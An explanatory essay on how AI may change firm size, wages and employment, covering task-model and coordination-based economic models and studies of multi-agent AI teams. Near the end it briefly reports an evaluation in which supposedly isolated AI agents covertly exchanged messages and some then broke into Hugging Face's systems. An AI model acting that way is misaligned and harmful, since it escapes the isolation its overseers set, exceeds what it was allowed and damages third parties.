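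For some questions, the choice between the task model and the hierarchy matters little. If AI could solve every problem, everyone would earn what an AI agent earns in the task model, and nearly as much in the hierarchy. In the example, someone who can solve everything would earn an agent's full rent, and someone who can solve nothing would earn 80 per cent of it, because her questions take up an agent's time. Relabelling is also harmless for questions about total output if nearly everyone can do the work that remains. It fails for questions about who gains and who loses before AI can solve everything, because that depends on what each person can solve and whom she can ask, which Φ does not include.

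## What if a problem needs a team?

In a knowledge hierarchy, the best expert could solve every problem herself if she had enough time. But many products require more kinds of work than any one person can do well. Software with a good manual, for example, needs both skilled coding and writing. A team's ability to make such products depends on how its members' skills fit together and how well they work in a team of that size. The standard task model leaves out team size because it assumes constant returns, so fifty people produce fifty times as much as one.

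### How finely should people divide the work?

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, used a continuum of tasks to ask why workers don't specialise without limit. They thought the main limit was usually the cost of getting specialists to work together, whereas Adam Smith thought it was the size of the market. A city has many paediatricians with nearly the same skills, so the market is big enough for them to specialise further. But parents often don't know what is wrong with a child, and would need to see several doctors if each one treated a single disease.

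In this model, output equals the amount of whichever task is done least, which is the CES function with σ = 0. A single undone task therefore stops production. In the usual model, leaving one task undone doesn't reduce output, because output is an integral over a continuum of tasks and a single task adds nothing to it.

Workers start out identical, and a team of $n$ gives each member an equal slice of the tasks. Each member then has $n$ times as long for each task as someone who does everything, and spends part of that time getting better at it. Coordination costs also grow with the team, because people shirk, hold each other up and misunderstand each other. Net output per member is

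$$y=AH^{\gamma}n^{\theta}-\lambda n^{\beta}$$

where $H$ is general knowledge, θ measures how much specialising helps, and λ and β set the cost of coordination. If β is larger than θ, costs eventually win, and the best team size is

$$n^*=\left(\frac{\theta AH^{\gamma}}{\beta\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta-\theta}}$$

Suppose $AH^\gamma$ is 10, θ is 0.5, and β and λ are both 1:

| Team size | Output per member | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
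|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Halving λ raises the best team size from 25 to 100 and doubles net output per member. If people know more and $AH^\gamma$ rises by 20 per cent as a result, the best size rises from 25 to 36 and net output per member rises by 44 per cent, because greater knowledge also makes a finer division of labour worthwhile.

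Becker and Murphy didn't consider automation, but we can add it to their model. If machines do half the tasks for free and need no coordination, people have twice as long for each remaining task, which multiplies a team's output before coordination costs by $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. The best team size and net output per member both rise eightfold, from 25 to 200. In the standard model with σ at zero, output per worker can at most double. The difference depends heavily on θ and on machines needing no coordination, but it means automation could lead to larger teams of narrower specialists.

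### Coders, writers and coordinators

Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind ask in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) what AI would do to firms and pay if team size matters. They separate two kinds of ability. *Competence* raises output per person by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while *coordination* determines how output per person changes as a firm grows.

Their example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the reverse scores. A firm's competence, $L$, depends on its members' average scores, $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$:

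$$L=\frac{2}{1/\bar y_1+1/\bar y_2}$$

This is again a CES function with σ = 0.5. A coder or a writer alone gets $2/(1/9+1)=1.8$. A coder and a writer together average 5 at each skill, so they get 5.

Here people bring all their abilities to the firm at once, whereas in the task model they have to divide their time. In the task model, the coder's best option would be to spend three-quarters of her time on writing, which would get her only 1.125. A pair in which each person did only one task would get 4.5. Pairing up would therefore quadruple output per person in the task model, compared with a 2.8-fold rise here. The task model already includes gains from combining specialists, so these gains don't distinguish the two models. It also assumes that everybody can trade tasks without needing a firm.

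The larger difference is in how output depends on firm size. Output per worker in a firm of $m$ workers is

$$\frac Fm=L\times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)}\times(1+m)^{\bar y_*-1}$$

where $\bar y_*$ is the members' average coordination score. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which soon levels off. The last factor is the net effect of having more colleagues to build on and more colleagues to keep track of. If $\bar y_*$ is below 1, it shrinks as the firm grows, and the best size is $1.75/(1-\bar y_*)-1$. Coders and writers score 0.75, so their best firm has six people.

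The example also has two coordinators, who score only 1 at each task but 0.97 at coordination. Output sells for 0.30 a unit, and anyone can earn 0.25 outside the industry:

| Workforce | Best firm | Output per person | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders only | 6 | 5.0 | 1.49 |
| Coders and writers | 6 | 13.8 | 4.13 |
| Coders, writers and coordinators | 7 | 13.0 | specialists 4.15, coordinators 2.41 |

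Coders' pay nearly triples when writers arrive, even though they code no better than before. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone, less than anyone else, but earns 2.41 in a team because she makes six other people more productive. Output per person falls slightly when coordinators join, since they do little coding or writing themselves, but total output rises from 165 to 182.

### Better than any one person, worse than the team

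Suppose firms can also rent copies of an AI system for 1 each, in the same units as pay. If the AI coordinates as well as the average person (0.78), it needs a score of about 4.7 at both tasks for an AI-only firm to produce as much per member as a team of coders and writers. An AI that scored 4 would be more than twice as good as any person in this economy working alone, but a firm made up of its copies would still produce less per member than the team.

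The team loses this advantage long before AI beats the specialists' score of 9 at their own work, because an AI that is fairly good at both tasks has no weakness for a partner to offset. After that point, people stay employed because their wages are low. A person will work for as little as 0.25, so the AI needs a score of nearly 19 before AI-only firms can undercut teams of coders and writers altogether.

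Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI. They also add a second, niche market with limited demand, while the main market will buy any amount at 0.30:

| AI | Best AI-only firm | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | earn 4.15 | earn 2.41 |
| Average human competence and coordination | about 7 copies | earn 2.90 | earn 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, average coordination | about 7 copies | earn 0.39 | earn 0.48 |
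| Coordination above 1, no better than the best people at tasks | as large as the market allows | all still work | some leave |
| Better than everyone at everything, coordination above 1 | as large as the market allows | still work in the niche market | leave |

More competent AI favours coordinators over specialists, because a coordinator makes every copy of the AI she works with more productive. But AI that is better at coordinating takes over her role. So two AI systems could improve equally on average and have opposite effects on whether coordinators or specialists earn more.

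Workers lose less than the falls in pay suggest. A human-only firm that breaks even pays its members the full value of what they make. When AI beats everyone at both tasks, specialists still make 13.8 units each and their pay still buys that many, but the price of a unit has fallen from 0.30 to about 0.03. They are poorer only because they also buy things that haven't become cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues found that automation always raises the average wage if machines are available at a constant cost. They measured wages in terms of what the economy produces, so the results here don't contradict theirs.

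Imas and colleagues argue that today's AI is competent but coordinates poorly, which should lead to smaller firms. They cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than others founded at the same time. The share of managers at these start-ups is also roughly 15 per cent lower. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that competent AI makes coordinators more valuable, unless the remaining managers are worth much more.

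### Copies of the same mind

People on a team can cover for one another's weaknesses, but identical copies of an AI all have the same weaknesses. Imas and colleagues relate this to a 2004 paper in which Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals.

In Hong and Page's theorem, people search for a better solution until they get stuck. The theorem assumes that wherever one person gets stuck short of the best answer, someone else in the population could improve on that person's solution. A large random group will then have someone who can help wherever the others get stuck, so it reaches the best answer. But the top scorers from a very large pool all think the same way, so they get stuck in the same places.

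The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that these assumptions practically contain the conclusion. If somebody can always help, a group that includes everybody can't fail, and a group of near-clones gains nothing from its size. The theorem doesn't show that diversity beats ability in general, and the members of real expert groups are rarely clones of one another. Defenders can reply that the theorem is still useful because it identifies when diversity helps.

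Thompson's objection is weaker for AI, because a firm that runs a thousand copies of one model does have a group of clones. The coders and writers gain from combining skills that both tasks need, whether or not they get stuck in different places, so their gain doesn't depend on the theorem.

The model has only one type of machine, but developers could train different AIs to specialize. Suppose one scored 9 and 1, and another scored 1 and 9. Each would get 1.8 alone, about the same as the average person, but firms could pair them just as they pair people. Human specialists would then earn about 0.94, compared with 2.90 when firms can rent only the average AI. Companies already adapt general models for particular uses, so this part of the human advantage may not last.

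### When firm boundaries don't matter

Imas and colleagues prove that the task model is a special case of their own. The two models give the same total output and allocation of tasks when people and machines divide their time among tasks, every firm assigns them in the best possible way, and output has constant returns to scale. Under these conditions, wages are also the same if firms use any machines.

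Merging two firms can't reduce output, because everyone can keep doing the same tasks. Splitting a well-organised firm into smaller copies of itself can't reduce output either, because constant returns mean that size brings no advantage. The number of firms and who works with whom therefore make no difference, so an economist can treat the whole economy as one list of tasks. The hump-shaped wage appears in this special case too.

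Constant returns can also be a good approximation for an industry even when no single firm has them. In the example, six coders produce 29.8 units. Twelve coders in one firm would produce only 57.2, but two firms of six produce 59.5, which is double the output of one such firm, apart from rounding. Imas and colleagues prove that this holds more generally, as long as AI-only firms have diminishing returns at large sizes. As the market grows, every firm's share of it shrinks towards zero, and the industry expands by adding similar firms.

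This is a good defence of the task model for questions about total output. It works less well for questions about pay, because part of a worker's value comes from how well her colleagues work when she is there. An economist could add "coordinating" to the list of tasks, but its weight would depend on firm size, which changes as AI improves.

### When do people leave?

The effect of coordination on employment is clearest when all people have the same abilities and mixed firms do best. People then leave the industry when

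$$\max_d\frac{y_d^H}{y_d^M}+\left(y_*^H-y_*^M\right)\ln(1+m^*)\;\le\;\frac{\underline w}{r}$$

The first term compares people (H) with machines (M) at the task where people do best. The second is people's advantage in coordination, which matters more when the best AI-only firm, $m^*$, is larger. The right side is what people can earn elsewhere, $\underline w$, divided by the rent of a machine, $r$. Under constant returns, the second term disappears and the condition becomes the one from the task model.

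In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as good as people at every task, and people can earn 0.6 of a machine's rent elsewhere. The first term is then 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so nobody would work in the industry under the task model. But people score 0.95 at coordination. If AI scores 0.80, the second term is 0.14 and the total is 0.64, which is enough to keep people in the industry. They leave when AI's score reaches about 0.88, even though they are still better at coordination.

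AI may replace people gradually or all at once, depending on how a firm's best output per member changes as its human share rises. If people and AI have complementary skills, firms that mix them do best and replace people a few at a time. If one group is better at both tasks and coordination, its advantages multiply, and firms do better by employing only that group. Human-only and AI-only firms then exist side by side until the AI-only firms become cheaper.

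Imas and colleagues show both cases with the coders and writers, after raising what people can earn elsewhere to 1:

| What improves | What stays fixed | Coders and writers at work |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score at both tasks, from 3 to 3.4 | AI coordination at 0.96 | falls smoothly from 4.6 to none at a score of about 3.3 |
| AI's coordination, from 0.80 to 1.04 | AI's score at both tasks, at 4 | falls from 12 to none at about 0.85 |

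In the second case, workers' pay has already fallen to what they can earn elsewhere by the time they leave, so the sudden loss of jobs doesn't suddenly cut their income. Real wages often adjust more slowly. If employers can't cut pay, human-only firms will fail earlier, and workers will lose income on the day they leave.

Changes inside firms can also reverse the effect of better AI on pay. In another example, better AI leads a firm to grow. Coordination is worth more in a larger firm, so the human coordinator's pay rises at first and falls only later. Studies that hold the firm fixed would miss the early rise and predict that her pay falls steadily as AI improves.

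### How well do AI agents work together?

Much therefore depends on whether AI agents become more or less productive as firms add more of them. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and task set, and allowed each team roughly the same total number of steps as the single agent.

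| Work | Single agent succeeds | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Common office work | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Planning steps in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams of agents did well where the work was close to separable, as the task model assumes, and badly where each step depended on the last. Financial analysis splits well because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making it. One team split the recipe, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

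Extra agents also tended to reduce success on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents have improved a great deal since then, so teams may now help with fewer of these tasks. But newer models may also be better at working together.

In this study, the teams' final results were wrong only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent's. Imas and colleagues cite the study for the claim that uncoordinated teams amplify errors up to 17.2 times, but that figure is an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, which is a less natural measure than how often the final result is wrong.

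Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among agents, but a firm deciding how large to grow needs to know how much it gains by adding more agents. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated this gain in September 2026. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This corresponds to an exponent of 0.48 to 0.68, where 1 would mean constant returns. Clark notes that returns diminish similarly in large groups of people.

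One reason for diminishing returns is that agents built on the same model make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a formula for how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some cases this number keeps growing with the team, and in others it approaches a limit. For example, if any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, ten agents provide as much evidence as about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of agents can provide as much as five.

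Another reason is that some steps have to wait for others. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates teams of agents on work where each step can start only after certain earlier ones. If a project has 100 one-hour steps and 40 of them must be done one after another, no team can finish in less than 40 hours, so a third agent saves little and a fourth saves nothing.

How much a team helps also depends on its goal. Pal, Wang and Buehler compared AI agents that shared a simulated world with agents that worked alone. Interaction helped most with "building and maintaining a technological ecology" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *SwarmWorld*), and less when the aim was one record-setting invention. Some agents became explorers, builders or maintainers without being assigned those roles.

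In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would have to design how groups of agents work together, at least for a while, but now thinks that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents will make AI dramatically more capable. According to Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents working for longer.

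A July 2026 break-in shows how hard coordination is to define. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Imas and colleagues present this as a coordination failure, because the agents didn't cleanly do the work they were given. Clark gives it as an example of agents achieving more together than separately. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model's coordination score combines how well agents work together with whether they work towards the firm's goals, and these agents did only the first.

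### How much depends on the formula for size?

Imas and colleagues call the formula for firm size in their example "a little 'ad hoc'". Their general results need only broad assumptions about how output grows, but the specific numbers depend on this formula. If we put Ord's exponents into it as coordination scores, the best AI-only firm has between two and five copies of the AI. Yet AI companies already run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems.

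Speed explains much of this gap. In Ord's analysis, a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well, but in theory could finish in half the time. If the same exponent of 0.5 held for larger teams, 100 agents would finish in a tenth of the time using ten times as many tokens. By this measure the extra tokens are wasted, but a company trying to fix a security hole before someone exploits it might gladly pay for them. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that the measure probably understates the economic value of AI teams for this reason.

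The formula doesn't fit human firms well either. For 100,000 people to be the best size for a company, their average coordination score would have to be about 0.99998. But people in large companies are not obviously better at cooperating than people in firms of six. Large companies have managers, rules and departments, so much of what the formula treats as personal ability probably comes from how the company is organised. If so, better organisation could help AI agents a lot even if the underlying models didn't improve.

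A coordination score of 1 is also less of a turning point for costs than for firm size. Above 1, output per copy grows without limit as a firm expands, so in a large enough market one AI firm produces nearly everything. But at a score of 1.01, a firm of a million copies produces only 15 per cent more per copy than it would at exactly 1, and a firm would need about $10^{30}$ copies to double its output per copy through size alone. At 1.1, it would need only a thousand. A market could therefore become concentrated well before its products became much cheaper. In the model, a firm can also rent any number of copies at the same price, which seems unlikely if one firm wants most of the world's computing power.

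The definition of equilibrium is also unusual. An industry is in equilibrium if no outsider could gain by replacing all of its firms, prices and wages while compensating anyone who would lose. Imas and colleagues use this definition partly because it guarantees that an equilibrium exists even when larger firms are always more productive, a case in which ordinary competition may not have one. It also ensures that the outcome is efficient and that even a giant AI firm only breaks even. A real firm with no serious rivals could charge far more than its costs. Customers would then get less of the benefit of cheap AI, but human-only firms that the model predicts would close could survive at the higher price.
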